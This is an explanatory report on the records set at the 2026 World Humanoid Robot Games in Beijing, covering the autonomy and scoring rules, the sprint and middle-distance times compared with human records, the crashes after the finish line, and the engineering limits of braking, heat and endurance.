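# Records set at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing

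## The two Games and how their events are scored

The World Humanoid Robot Games are a sports competition for robots with a torso, two arms and two legs. Beijing has hosted both editions so far, in August 2025 and from 22 to 26 August 2026, at the National Speed Skating Oval. At the second edition, robots covered three distances faster than any human runner has. According to Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026), the best times were 8.64 seconds for the 100 metres, 38.15 seconds for the 400 metres and 2 minutes 21.64 seconds for the 1,500 metres. The men's world records are 9.58 seconds, 43.03 seconds and 3 minutes 26 seconds. A robot also jumped 3.40 metres high from a standing position. A year earlier, the winner of the 100 metres took 21.50 seconds, and the best high jump was 96 centimetres. Progress was less consistent in other events. In the 4×100-metre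 relay, only one team completed the race and reached the final, and it took more than four minutes.

The World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation based in Beijing, names four organisers of the 2026 Games: the Beijing municipal government, the state broadcaster China Media Group, the World Robot Cooperation Organization, and the Asia-Pacific arm of RoboCup, the international robot football competition. The same four ran the first edition.

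Beijing hosts the Games as part of its industrial policy, and its officials say so openly. The city has nearly a quarter of China's makers of complete robots, according to Beijing Daily's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games to Run in Beijing in August!* (2026), and treats humanoid robotics as a priority industry. Jiang Guangzhi, who directs the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, expects many of the competition rules to become technical standards. Robots that master the practical tasks "can turn medals into orders", Jiang told reporters in Xinhua's *Robot participation quadruples at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). In April Jiang had also said that the Games would supply data to the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which built Tiangong Ultra, the robot with the fastest times. The host city therefore had a stake in the results. That is no reason to distrust the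 recorded times, but much of the reporting on the Games comes from city and state media.

The number of events roughly doubled from the 2025 Games to the 2026 Games, and the number of robots roughly quadrupled. Most of the figures below come from the Beijing Municipal Government's *2025 World Humanoid Robot Games Opens* (2025) and *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
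| Days of competition | 3 | 5 |
| Teams | 280 | 666 |
| Robots | over 500 | 2,056 |
| Countries | 16 | 16 |
| Events | 26 | 51 |
| Practical tasks among the events | 6 | 21 |
| Individual contests | 487 | 1,301 |
| Referees | 123 | 223 |

Almost all the teams and robots at the 2026 Games were Chinese. Xinhua reported 641 teams and 1,975 robots from China, which leaves 25 teams and 81 robots from elsewhere.

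Of the 51 events in 2026, 30 were competition events, which were sporting contests such as races, jumps, football, dance and fighting. The other 21 were scenario-based events, which included practical tasks in a mock or real home, hotel, shop, factory or emergency, and eight precision tests for robot hands. The 2025 programme was much narrower. The organising committee's first rulebook, *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则（第一批）* (2025世界人形机器人运动会组委会, 2025), covers ten sporting events, two dance events and six practical tasks in a factory, a hospital and a hotel.

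The new sporting events included weightlifting, tug of war, table tennis, cheerleading, street dance, ballroom dance and touhu, an old Chinese game in which players throw arrows into a pot. Organisers also added a long jump, which is a separate event from the 2025 standing long jump, so marks from the two should not be compared. The new practical events included sorting library books, restocking shops, inspecting gardens and charging cars. Another new event, a kind of pentathlon, combined sport and practical work by having robots complete five handling and carrying tasks along a 100-metre track.

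In June, Beijing Daily reported that the practical tasks would move from purpose-built arenas to real factories, hotels and model homes. The city's August guide mentioned six events in real settings.

### What counts as a humanoid robot

Under the 2025 rulebook, a robot needed a torso, arms and two legs, though it could use wheels instead of walking in the practical tasks. It had to carry its own power and be a single unit, without parts that detached or trailed on cables. Teams could not place markers around the venue for navigation. In the races, jumps and football, the distance from the robot's effective centre of gravity to the soles of its feet, at full stretch, had to be between 40 and 70 percent of its height. The rulebook has no explanation for this limit, but it probably excludes robots whose legs make up nearly all of their height. Robots in the standing jumps could not use springs,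 launching devices or any other aid.

Teams could buy or rent a robot instead of building one, so the same model competed under many different names. The changes the city announced for 2026 concerned autonomy, time limits and the difficulty of particular events, and did not alter this definition.

The 2025 rulebook had one class for each race, but in 2026 the 100 and 400 metres each had a large-size and a small-size class with separate winners. Robots in the large-size class set all the marks that beat human records in those two races. The small-size winners ran the 100 metres in 11.98 seconds, as 陈 (2026) reported in *第二届世界人形机器人运动会闭幕 机器人“运动员”挥手告别*, and the 400 metres in 45.66 seconds. Weightlifting had classes based on the robot's weight instead, with one below 40 kilograms and another from 40 to 80, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会｜机器人赛场炫技 练的都是真本事* (2026).

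### Who controls the robot

In 2025 most teams could either steer their robot by wireless remote control from a marked zone beside the track or let it run fully autonomously, with nobody steering it after the start command. Teams declared their choice before the race and could not change it midway. The rulebook required autonomy in gymnastics and dance, while football followed the separate rules of RoboCup Asia-Pacific.

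To favour autonomous robots, the organisers multiplied race times by a coefficient of 1 for remote control and 0.8 for full autonomy. An autonomous robot could therefore beat a remote-controlled rival while taking up to 25 percent longer. For example, an autonomous robot that ran 100 metres in 37 seconds would have had a final result of 29.6 seconds, beating a remote-controlled robot that took 30 seconds.

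The coefficient applied to the 100, 400 and 1,500 metres, the relay and the obstacle race, but not to the standing jumps, where a robot had three attempts and the best one counted without adjustment. The 2025 race rankings therefore depended on more than speed, and any comparison with 2026 or with human runners has to use raw times.

The organisers removed the choice in stages. In April 2026 they announced that the 100 metres would be for autonomous robots only, and in June they extended this to the 400 metres, the 1,500 metres and the 4×100-metre relay (阳, 2026, *机器人“全自主”奔跑！世界人形机器人运动会再升级*). The city's August guide then required robots to complete all track events and all other competition events, which include the jumps, autonomously, except for the 100-metre and 400-metre obstacle races. People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) described the rule in the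 same terms after the closing ceremony. There is some doubt about the fighting events, because other accounts list kickboxing as a further exception, but the events with the headline records were all autonomous.

For the obstacle races, by contrast, the organisers dropped the coefficient that penalised remote control, so teams could still steer their robots, now without a penalty. They wanted these races to test whether a robot could get over rough ground at all.

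Referees enforced the autonomy rule in the call room, where robots report before their event. They checked that each runner was in autonomous mode, measured its height and inspected its feet, according to 新京报's *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026). Soles had to be rubber, and spikes were banned. At most two human operators could accompany each robot. Cui Jie, who refereed the standing high jump in both years, told Global Times that many events had previously relied on remote control and that the shift to autonomy was clearest in running.

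"Fully autonomous" is a rule about what people may do during the event, not a measure of how much the robot has to decide for itself. It covers both a standing jump, which involves almost no decisions once it has begun, and a football match, which involves a great many.

Teams could use remote control in the practical tasks, but it lowered their scores. Gong Xiao, deputy director of the China Software Testing Center, told People's Daily that autonomous work had a weighting of 1.0 and remote control only 0.5. A team that steered its robot therefore had to do more than twice as well as an autonomous rival to finish ahead of it. Some teams still used remote control, including one from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications that wanted data from the robot-hand events. Its captain told 北京日报 (*北京高校代表队摘金夺银 大学生成为亮眼“科创生力军*, 2026) that the team would use the recordings to train neural networks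 to do the same work unaided.

Time limits and penalties also affect the race results. Between 2025 and 2026, organisers cut the limit from three minutes to one for the 100 metres, from 15 minutes to five for the 400 metres and from 40 minutes to 15 for the 1,500 metres. Under the 2025 rules, a robot had two seconds added to its time if it lifted a foot between the call to its marks and the gun, and five seconds if it left its lane and got in another robot's way. Penalties continued in 2026, and at least one winning time, the 45.66 seconds in the small-size 400 metres, includes one.

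### What "record" means here

A record at these Games is the best mark a robot has set there. People's Daily accurately called the 8.64-second sprint a "Games record". World Athletics, which ratifies records in human athletics, is not involved. There had been only one earlier edition, so a robot could set a Games record by beating a single previous winner, from a year when many robots could barely run. It is therefore unsurprising that records fell in 2026, but the size of the margins needs explaining.

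Newspapers have used the word "record" more loosely. 北京青年报's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会｜“天工”机器人为何能屡破赛事纪录* (2026) says Tiangong robots broke "world records", which can mean that a robot beat either the human record or the best earlier robot. Global Times was enthusiastic but added that robot and human events are not directly comparable because their rules and conditions differ. In the high jump, for example, the human record of 2.45 metres was set with a run-up, while the robots jumped from a standstill.

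Some marks were also set outside the competition. The opening-night high jump of 2.88 metres, which was reported around the world, was part of a demonstration during the ceremony, according to both 新京报 and Beijing Municipal Government's *World Humanoid Robot Games open in Beijing* (2026). The 3.40-metre jump came three days later.

Humanoid robot sport has the beginnings of a governing body. At the close of the first Games, the World Robot Cooperation Organization, RoboCup Asia-Pacific, the Global Digital Economy Cities Alliance and the Chinese Institute of Electronics founded a federation. *Federation for humanoid robot sports launches at World Humanoid Robot Games* (Wang, 2025) calls it the World Humanoid Robotics Games Federation; another English version of the name is World Humanoid Robot Sports Federation. The first two founders also organise the Games, but the federation itself was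 not among the four organisers of the 2026 Games. It intends to run competitions and set common standards for performance tests, safety and rules. If it succeeds, a robot record could one day have meaning beyond a single event in Beijing.

### Makers, robots and teams

The same result often appears under different names, because some reporters name the maker, others the robot and others the team. For example, Beijing Daily's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* (2026) credits the 9.39-second 100-metre run on the opening night to the Tianzhuo team, while 新京报 credits it to Tiangong Ultra, the team's robot. The winning 1,500-metre run and the 3.40-metre high jump are also credited to the team in some reports and to the robot in others.

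| Name | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| X-Humanoid | A maker: the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, also translated as Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center |
| Tiangong (sometimes "Tien Kung") | X-Humanoid's family of humanoid robots |
| Tiangong Ultra | The large robot that won the 100, 400 and 1,500 metres in 2026 |
| Tiangong Omni | The robot that won the small-size 400 metres in 2026 |
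| Team Tiangong, Tianzhuo | Teams that competed with Tiangong robots |
| Tianjiao, Tianxiao | Further team names; Tianxiao won the small-size 100 metres |
| Unitree | A maker; its robots won the 400 and 1,500 metres in 2025 |
| Honor | A phone maker with several running teams in 2026 |
| AgiBot | A maker with separate Shanghai and Chengdu teams |

According to 新京报's *开赛两天连超人类纪录！解析天工Ultra如何竞速突围* (2026), X-Humanoid brought four models to the 2026 Games: Ultra, Omni, Tiangong 3.0 for the emergency task and the pentathlon, and Tianyi 2.5-TE for indoor work and the robot-hand events. The centre also lent its hardware and software to others. Its deputy general manager, Wang Haihua, told 北京青年报 that it had joined with more than 30 universities, research institutes and companies to field over 60 teams with nearly 200 robots. Some of these teams had joint names, including the winner of the heavyweight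 weightlifting, a joint team of X-Humanoid and a university.

The rules may have encouraged this. In 2025 a team could enter only one robot per event, except in the relay and group dance. If that limit still held in 2026, a maker that wanted several robots in the same final needed several teams. Tiangong Ultra took the first four places in the long jump. *38.15秒，天工Ultra夺得人形机器人400米赛跑大型组冠军！* (张, 2026) reports that Honor also had more than one team in the large-size 400 metres, where they came second and fourth. A final with four teams may therefore include only one or two robot designs.

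### Medals

The medal table also ranks teams rather than makers. Team Tiangong came first in 2026 with five golds and four bronzes, according to the technology site 快科技's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会奖牌榜出炉！捂脸跑的天工机器人赛队第一* (2026). AgiBot's Shanghai team was second with four golds, four silvers and a bronze, and its Chengdu team was third with four golds and a bronze. Tianzhuo was fourth and Tianjiao fifth. Teams from Germany, the Netherlands and Italy also won medals.

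AgiBot ranks first when medals are counted by company, with 18 golds, 16 silvers and 12 bronzes. It was competing at the Games for the first time and used only robots already in mass production. Its robot hands won seven of the eight golds for precision work, a different kind of event from the ones that made headlines.

The first Games offered 26 golds, and those in athletics were spread across more makers than in 2026. X-Humanoid entered 16 events, more than any other team according to Yicai Global's *First ‘Robot Olympics’ Kick Off in Beijing*, and won the 100 metres with an earlier Tiangong Ultra. Unitree won the 400 and 1,500 metres, and the L7, a robot from the Chinese company Robotera, won the standing high jump. Tsinghua University's football team won the large-size five-a-side tournament that year and again in 2026.

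## The 100 metres

X-Humanoid's Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres at both Games. In 2026 it ran 9.39 seconds on the opening night, 8.86 seconds in the semifinal on 25 August and 8.64 seconds in the final on 26 August. All three times beat the human world record of 9.58 seconds, which Usain Bolt set in Berlin in 2009.

More than one team's robot set these times. Tianzhuo recorded the 9.39-second run, but the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) names the Tianjiao team as the winner of the final. Teams also replaced robots that broke during the Games with backups, according to *Exclusive-After outrunning Bolt, China's robot champion races towards real-world work* (Baptista, 2026), an interview with Jack Guo, the engineer who leads Tiangong Ultra's development.

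### Sprint tests before the Games

In April 2026 Unitree announced that its H1 robot had reached a peak speed of 10 metres per second, as CGTN reported in *Humanoid robot reaches 10 m/s in test, company says* (2026). The company's founder, Wang Xingxing, had already predicted that a humanoid robot would run 100 metres in under 10 seconds by the middle of the year. That would require a peak speed well above 10 metres per second, because a robot loses time while it accelerates from a standstill. In August Unitree claimed a top speed of 12.66 metres per second for a newer robot, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026).

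Honor's Lightning robot ran the 100 metres in 9.32 seconds in a trial just before the Games, with a peak speed of 14.5 metres per second, according to company figures in Ibrahim and Chan (2026), *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans*. Its average speed was 10.73 metres per second, so it spent much of the distance getting up to speed. Lightning had won Beijing's humanoid half-marathon in April, and Honor had since lengthened the robot's legs by 10 centimetres (Majumdar, 2026, *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record*).

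### The three record runs

Lightning and Tiangong Ultra met in a heat on the opening night. Lightning led early, but Tiangong Ultra overtook it near the finish and won in 9.39 seconds to Lightning's 9.47, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record at Beijing games* (2026). Humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra clocks 9.39 seconds in 100 metre sprint* lists a Unitree robot third in 12.41 seconds. Global Times later called this race a demonstration, but the city and the state broadcaster both treat it as part of the preliminary round.

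The winner, Tiangong Ultra, stood still for almost a second after the signal, apparently because it had failed to detect the signal, AsiaOne reported in *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026). Bolt's reaction time in Berlin was 0.146 seconds. Iain Hunter, a professor of exercise science at Brigham Young University, estimated that Bolt would have passed the five-metre mark almost two seconds ahead of the robot. Tiangong Ultra would therefore have made up about two seconds on him over the other 95 metres.

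Subtracting the delay gives a better idea of how fast the robot ran. If it waited 0.9 seconds, it then covered the distance in about 8.5 seconds, whereas Bolt took 9.43 seconds after his reaction time. Tiangong Ultra took more than 50 steps, averaging less than 2 metres each, at roughly six a second, while Bolt took 41 steps, averaging 2.4 metres, at about four a second. Parunchaya Jamkrajang, a sports scientist at Mahidol University in Thailand, told AsiaOne that short steps could help a robot keep its balance, because it would fall if its stride became too wide.

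Tiangong Ultra also appeared to keep its speed to the end, whereas even the best human sprinters tire and slow over the last 20 metres. An X-Humanoid engineer told Global Times after the heat that the robot started and accelerated more slowly than Lightning but had a higher top speed.

Two more Tiangong robots may have beaten 9.39 seconds in the preliminaries. Global Times lists times of 9.34 and 9.32 seconds for Tiangong robots from other teams, and Xinhua's *Humanoid robots beat men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports a 9.32-second run two hours after the first record. Honor's trial time was also 9.32 seconds, so somebody may have confused the two runs. Most later reports give 8.86 seconds as the next record after 9.39.

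The 8.86-second run came in the semifinal of the large-size class, according to Reuters. Global Times calls the round a repechage, normally a second chance for runners who have not yet qualified. It reports that Lightning ran 8.94 seconds in that round, much faster than its trial before the Games.

Much of Tiangong Ultra's improvement between the heat and the semifinal probably came from a faster start. Its time fell by 0.53 seconds, and Guo estimated that his team had cut about half a second from the robot's starting response. That could explain nearly all of the difference, so the robot may have run no faster once it was moving.

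The team then worked on outright speed. X-Humanoid had arrived with three running programs, one well tested and two that were faster in simulation but less tested, and it used a different one in each of the three record races. Between rounds, engineers worked through several nights at their test site. On the morning of the final, they were still testing a newly trained program, which worked repeatedly in trials but failed on the competition track.

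In the final, Tiangong Ultra reacted faster and again accelerated late. Guo told Baptista that its heavy legs held it back at first, but above about 10 metres per second it could keep gaining speed while it caught its rivals. It finished in 8.64 seconds, which the Associated Press first published as 8.84 and then corrected.

| Race | Robot | Time (seconds) | Average speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
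| Honor's trial before the Games | Lightning | 9.32 | 10.73 |
| Opening-night heat | Tiangong Ultra | 9.39 | 10.65 |
| Opening-night heat | Lightning | 9.47 | 10.56 |
| Opening-night heat | Unitree robot | 12.41 | 8.06 |
| Large-size semifinal round | Tiangong Ultra | 8.86 | 11.29 |
| Large-size semifinal round | Lightning | 8.94 | 11.19 |
| Large-size final | Tiangong Ultra | 8.64 | 11.57 |
| Small-size final | Tianxiao team's robot | 11.98 | 8.35 |
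| Human world record, 2009 | (Usain Bolt) | 9.58 | 10.44 |

The winning robot averaged almost 42 kilometres per hour. At the pace of his 2009 world record in Berlin, Usain Bolt would have been about ten metres short of the line when the robot finished.

### Timing, start and lane

The organisers gave results to a hundredth of a second, but little information is available about how they timed the races. Humanoid.guide warned against treating the first run's 9.39 seconds as equivalent to an athletics record without more detail on timing, the start procedure and how the robots operated. Hand timing typically gives a 100-metre time about a quarter of a second faster than electronic timing. An error of that size would cancel the 0.19 seconds by which the first run beat Bolt's record, but not the margins of 0.72 and 0.94 seconds in the semifinal and final.

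The robots started upright and without blocks. This was a disadvantage, because blocks let a human sprinter push backwards hard from the first step. Hunter thought robots could get "a lot faster" with blocks.

Each robot had to keep to its lane without a person steering it. According to Xinhua's *What 9.39 seconds says about human ingenuity* (2026), engineers had improved Tiangong Ultra's navigation so that the robot could hold its course at speed without relying on the track markings. The track was flat, and there was no wind because the Oval is an indoor arena.

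### How much faster than in 2025?

Most reports compare the 2026 times with a 2025 winning time of 21.50 seconds. That was an adjusted time, which included the 0.8 coefficient for autonomous robots, but AsiaOne, Baptista and colleagues, Beijing Daily and Xinhua all treat it as the time on the clock.

The 2025 event began with 90 robots in 23 groups, and four reached the final on 17 August, as Yu (2025) reported in *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing*. Two were remote-controlled Unitree H1s and two were autonomous Tiangong Ultras. The H1s led at the start and finished in 22.08 and 24.53 seconds, but one of the Tiangong Ultras won gold in 21.50 seconds.

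Yu does not specify whether Tiangong Ultra's 21.50 seconds was the time before or after the adjustment, but it must be the adjusted time. According to People's Daily, an H1 crossed the line first, and a raw time of 21.50 seconds would have put Tiangong Ultra ahead of the H1 that took 22.08. Dividing 21.50 by 0.8 gives a raw time of about 26.9 seconds, which would mean the gold medallist finished behind both H1s and nearly five seconds after the first of them.

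The H1s had run even faster the day before, with times of nearly 20 seconds in the semifinals. There are therefore several possible baselines for the improvement to 8.64 seconds:

| 2025 baseline | Time (seconds) | Speed of the 2026 winner relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra, adjusted time | 21.50 | 2.5 times as fast |
| Tiangong Ultra, calculated raw time | 26.9 | 3.1 times as fast |
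| First H1 in the final, remote control | 22.08 | 2.6 times as fast |
| H1s in the semifinals, remote control | about 20 | 2.3 times as fast |

The raw time of 26.9 seconds is the right baseline for progress in autonomous sprinting, because the 2026 robots also ran without human steering. The usual comparison understates that progress. The H1s' semifinal times are a better baseline for the speed of humanoid robots in general, whether or not a person steers them, and the gain over those times is smaller. The 21.50 seconds is a poor baseline for either purpose, because it is an adjusted time being compared with a raw one.

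Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) gives a different best time for the first Games, "over 12 seconds". This is probably a mistake, as it is far shorter than every other reported time from 2025. Even the small-size winner of 2026, at 11.98 seconds, was much faster than the fastest robots of 2025.

### Crashes and fires

None of the three record runs ended with a controlled stop. On the opening night, Tiangong Ultra lost its balance right after finishing and crashed, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). In race video, it held its top speed until it hit a padded wall.

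In one semifinal, the organisers used a thick mat beyond the finish line to stop the robots. Tiangong Ultra hit the mat and collapsed, and a small fire broke out in its torso, Baptista and colleagues reported. A robot in the other semifinal broke apart mid-race.

Several robots, including the winner, hit the barrier after the final. Sparks flew from some of them, and staff sprayed the fallen robots with fire extinguishers. Almost all the robots left on stretchers, according to the Associated Press's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). A photograph in OPB's copy of the story shows officials putting out a fire on one robot.

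Some robots collapsed as soon as the starting pistol fired, according to Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026). Falls were also common in 2025, when the robots moved at a third to a half of their 2026 speeds. At the higher speeds, a crash could put a robot out of action, and repair crews had to work on damaged robots between races. Guo recalled that robots' legs and waists had broken earlier in development.

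### Why stopping is hard

Tiangong Ultra weighs 75 kilograms and can exceed 17 metres per second, according to Baptista. At 17 metres per second, it has about 10,800 joules of kinetic energy, as much as it would have after falling from a height of nearly 15 metres. Kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so at half that speed the robot would have a quarter as much energy to lose in stopping.

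Stopping distance also grows with the square of the speed. A robot slowing steadily by 5 metres per second every second, about half the acceleration of gravity, would need 3.4 seconds and 29 metres to stop from 17 metres per second. Its legs and feet would have to absorb or shed about 3 kilowatts on average. Braking harder would shorten the distance but increase the load on the legs.

The robot also has to stay upright as it brakes. The ground pushes backwards on its feet while its body keeps moving forwards, which tends to tip it over. To prevent this, the robot has to put its feet down further ahead of its body and lean back, by about 27 degrees at the rate of braking in this example. It would also have to keep changing its steps as it slowed, because a step that works at 17 metres per second would not work at 10. It would have little time to correct an error, since at top speed it travels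 1.7 metres in a tenth of a second.

TechRadar's *Robots have smashed human world records for the 100m sprint* (2026), published during the Games, reported that researchers had managed to bring sprinting robots to a stop in simulation but not in reality. Tang Jian, X-Humanoid's chief technology officer, told Yicai Global that motion control becomes "extremely challenging at very high speeds". He scored current humanoid robots 60 out of 100 and said the other 40 points depend on stable control over long periods.

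The short run-off beyond the finish made the crashes more likely, since even a robot with good brakes might have hit the mat. Human sprinters can slow down gradually and follow the track into the bend, but the robots could only accelerate in a straight line, according to Scott Walter, who researches robotics companies for the investment fund RoboStrategy and spoke to Live Science for *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026). The crashes alone do not prove that Tiangong Ultra was unable to brake, but Guo described braking as a major challenge.

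Teams also had little reason to solve the problem. The clock stops at the finish line, so a controlled stop doesn't improve a robot's time. Stronger legs for braking could even slow the robot down by adding weight. Teams did need a working robot for the next round, but they could repair the damaged one or use a backup.

A 100-metre sprint is still a demanding test of some abilities, because the robot has to respond to the start, produce a lot of power, balance through dozens of rapid steps and stay in its lane, all without breaking. Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical and aerospace engineering at UCLA, called the 8.86-second run "a significant milestone" because of what that speed requires of a two-legged robot. Hong added that the fall raised harder questions about whether robots can stop safely, recognise unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes, as Rojas (2026) reported in *A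 Beijing track robot crossed the 100 meter line in 8.86 seconds*.

Jamkrajang told AsiaOne that a robot able to change direction, or to detect an obstacle and slow down, would be more impressive than one that was simply faster. A robot can win the 100 metres without either ability, because it runs in a straight line for about nine seconds and never has to slow down for an obstacle. Guo's plans for Tiangong Ultra include a lighter body, stronger braking and a safer posture.

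## The 400 and 1,500 metres

Tiangong Ultra robots also won the two longer track races, both on 23 August 2026. Team Tiangong's robot ran the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, and Tianzhuo's ran the 1,500 metres in 2 minutes 21.64 seconds. The human records are 43.03 seconds, set by Wayde van Niekerk of South Africa at the 2016 Olympics, and 3 minutes 26 seconds, set by Hicham El Guerrouj of Morocco in 1998. The robots' times were 11 percent shorter than the human record over 400 metres and 31 percent shorter over 1,500 metres.

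### The 400 metres

Tiangong Ultra had already beaten van Niekerk's time in the heats. It ran 39.70 seconds on the evening of 22 August, according to IT之家's *39.70s！北京人形天工Ultra打破人类400米记录，夺得比赛第一* (2026), and the winning time in the final was 1.55 seconds faster. The other three finalists all used Honor's Lightning, and they beat the human record too. Global Times lists the lanes and times:

| Place | Team | Robot | Lane | Time (seconds) | Average speed (metres per second) |
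|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tiangong | Tiangong Ultra | 4 | 38.15 | 10.49 |
| 2 | Zhuifeng Zaizai | Lightning | 3 | 39.45 | 10.14 |
| 3 | Jinghong Power | Lightning | 2 | 39.66 | 10.09 |
| 4 | Honor Shuangchi | Lightning | 1 | 40.08 | 9.98 |

*Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tiangong robot that tripped over a fallen rival, recovered its balance and finished in 38.15 seconds. The stumble probably happened in a different race, because all four finalists finished within two seconds of each other and none had time to fall and get up again.

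In the small-size class, which Yicai describes as open to robots up to 1.4 metres tall, Tiangong Omni won in 45.66 seconds, an average of 8.76 metres per second. X-Humanoid had hoped to beat the human record in this class too, its motion-control specialist Han Gang told 新京报.

Omni's official time includes a penalty, so it may have run the 400 metres faster than van Niekerk's record. The 2025 rulebook added three seconds for cutting inside a bend. If Omni received that penalty, it ran the distance in 42.66 seconds, slightly faster than the record. If it received the two-second penalty for lifting a foot before the gun, its time was 43.66 seconds, which would not beat the record.

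### The 1,500 metres

Thirty-four teams competed in the 1,500-metre final, according to 每经网's *2分21秒63 天卓队夺得人形机器人1500米冠军* (2026). The Fei Lei Shen team came second in 2 minutes 30.00 seconds, and Fenghuo Shandian came third in 2 minutes 30.22 seconds. Sun and colleagues say a Lightning robot ran the third-place time.

每经网 gives the winning time as 2 minutes 21.63 seconds, a hundredth of a second faster than in most other reports, and the gap between second and third place as 0.222 seconds. The timing system therefore seems to have recorded thousandths of a second, and the two reported winning times probably differ only in rounding.

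新京报 reported that the first six robots in the 1,500 metres all beat El Guerrouj's record. *从“害羞狂奔”到1500米耐力赛，机器人一天多次刷新人类纪录* (刘, 2026) reports that other robots did much worse and several teams did not finish.

The robots probably ran in several groups, as in the 2025 final. The 2025 rules allowed up to four robots on the track at once, each in its own lane with an empty lane beside it. Human 1,500-metre runners do not have to stay in lanes and can follow the inside of the track.

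### Speed over distance

| Distance | Winning robot's average speed (metres per second) | Human record holder's average speed (metres per second) | Robot faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 11.57 | 10.44 | 11 percent |
| 400 metres | 10.49 | 9.30 | 13 percent |
| 1,500 metres | 10.59 | 7.28 | 45 percent |

The average speed of the human record is 22 percent lower over 1,500 metres than over 400 metres, but the winning robot's was 1 percent higher over the longer distance. 新京报 gives the human record for 1,000 metres as 2 minutes 11.83 seconds. At an even pace, the 1,500-metre winner would have covered nearly 1,400 metres in that time.

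The slight rise is probably due to the standing start. A robot loses time while it gets up to speed, which lowers its average more over 400 metres than over 1,500. If each winner lost half a second at the start, both ran at about the same speed once they were moving, but losing so little time would require accelerating about as fast as a falling object. At half that acceleration, each would lose just over a second, and the running speeds would be about 10.8 metres per second for the 400 metres and 10.7 for the 1,500. The robot therefore probably ran slightly slower over the longer distance.

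A person slows down much more because of how muscles get their energy. Muscles can release a lot of energy quickly without oxygen, but not for much more than a minute. Over longer distances they depend mainly on energy released with oxygen, and the heart and lungs can only supply oxygen at a limited rate. A 1,500-metre runner therefore has to run more slowly than a 400-metre runner.

An electric motor has no such change of fuel, so it can produce as much power in the second minute of a race as in the first if the battery can still supply the current and the motor has not overheated.

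### What limits a robot

Heat is a robot's closest equivalent to fatigue. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to the current through it, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces about four times the heat. In a short race, the metal parts can absorb much of this heat. In a longer one, the robot has to shed heat almost as fast as it produces it, or reduce its power before the motors are damaged. Copper's resistance also rises with temperature, so a winding that is 50 degrees hotter produces about 20 percent more heat from the same current.

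Heat can also make a robot less stable. Han told Liu that as the joints warm up, their behaviour changes and the robot's movements can drift from the ones it learned in training. A robot might lean correctly through the bends on its first lap but struggle to after three or four. Teams therefore have to compromise between running fast and keeping the joints cool.

Overheating can be a problem even over 400 metres. Tiangong Omni ran with its hands held up near its face, which made it one of the most popular robots at the Games. Han explained in Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) that if the robot had swung its arms like a human sprinter, its shoulders would have overheated and it would have used too much energy to last the distance. The hips become more of a concern in races as long as a half-marathon.

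Track races mainly require the battery to deliver a lot of power at once. Guo, who leads Tiangong Ultra's development, told Sun and colleagues that the races had put higher demands on the power electronics and on the battery's ability to discharge quickly. Total energy is less of a problem. If a robot drew an illustrative 5 kilowatts throughout the 1,500 metres, it would use only about 0.2 kilowatt-hours in 2 minutes 22 seconds. Fifty minutes at the same power would take more than 4 kilowatt-hours, which would mean a heavy load of batteries for a running robot. The 2025 rules did not let teams change batteries during track races.

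In 2025 the bends at the Oval had an inner radius of 24 metres, compared with 36.5 metres on a standard outdoor track, and the lanes in use had radii of roughly 25 to 33 metres. If the layout was the same in 2026, a robot running at 10.5 metres per second had to lean inwards by about 24 degrees in the tightest lane and 19 degrees in the widest. A person running at 400-metre record pace leans by about 14 degrees in the inside lane of a standard track. At 10.5 metres per second in the Oval's tightest lane, a robot's legs would have to push about 10 percent harder than on the straight, and its feet would need enough grip to resist a sideways force of 45 percent of its weight.

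The robots in the large-size 400-metre final finished in order from the outermost lane to the innermost. The outer lanes' gentler bends may have helped, but one race with four robots is too little evidence to be sure.

The robots in the longer races ran through bends at around 10 metres per second. Scott Walter's remark to Live Science about robots that could only accelerate in a straight line therefore can't be true of them, though it may fit those prepared for the 100 metres.

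A longer race also gives a robot more chances to fall. Tiangong Ultra took just under 2 metres per step in its first 100-metre record, so it would need more than 750 steps of that length to run 1,500 metres. If a robot had a one in 1,000 chance of falling at each step, it would run 100 metres without falling about 95 percent of the time, but 1,500 metres less than half the time. Under the 2025 rules, the clock kept running after a fall, and operators needed a referee's permission before they could lift the robot up. A robot running at the winner's speed would lose more than 100 metres if it spent ten seconds on the ground.

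### Compared with 2025

Remotely controlled Unitree H1 robots won both races at the first Games. The 400-metre winner, from a team called Gaoyi Technology, took 1 minute 28.03 seconds. The 1,500-metre winner, from a Beijing subsidiary of Unitree, took 6 minutes 34.40 seconds. Tiangong Ultras finished second and third in the 400 metres and second in the 1,500.

These are times on the clock, unlike the 21.50 seconds usually given for the 2025 100 metres, so they make a better baseline. The 2026 winners were 2.3 times as fast over 400 metres and 2.8 times as fast over 1,500. The larger gain over 1,500 metres came partly from better endurance. In 2025 the winning H1s averaged 4.54 metres per second over 400 metres but only 3.80 over 1,500, a drop of 16 percent.

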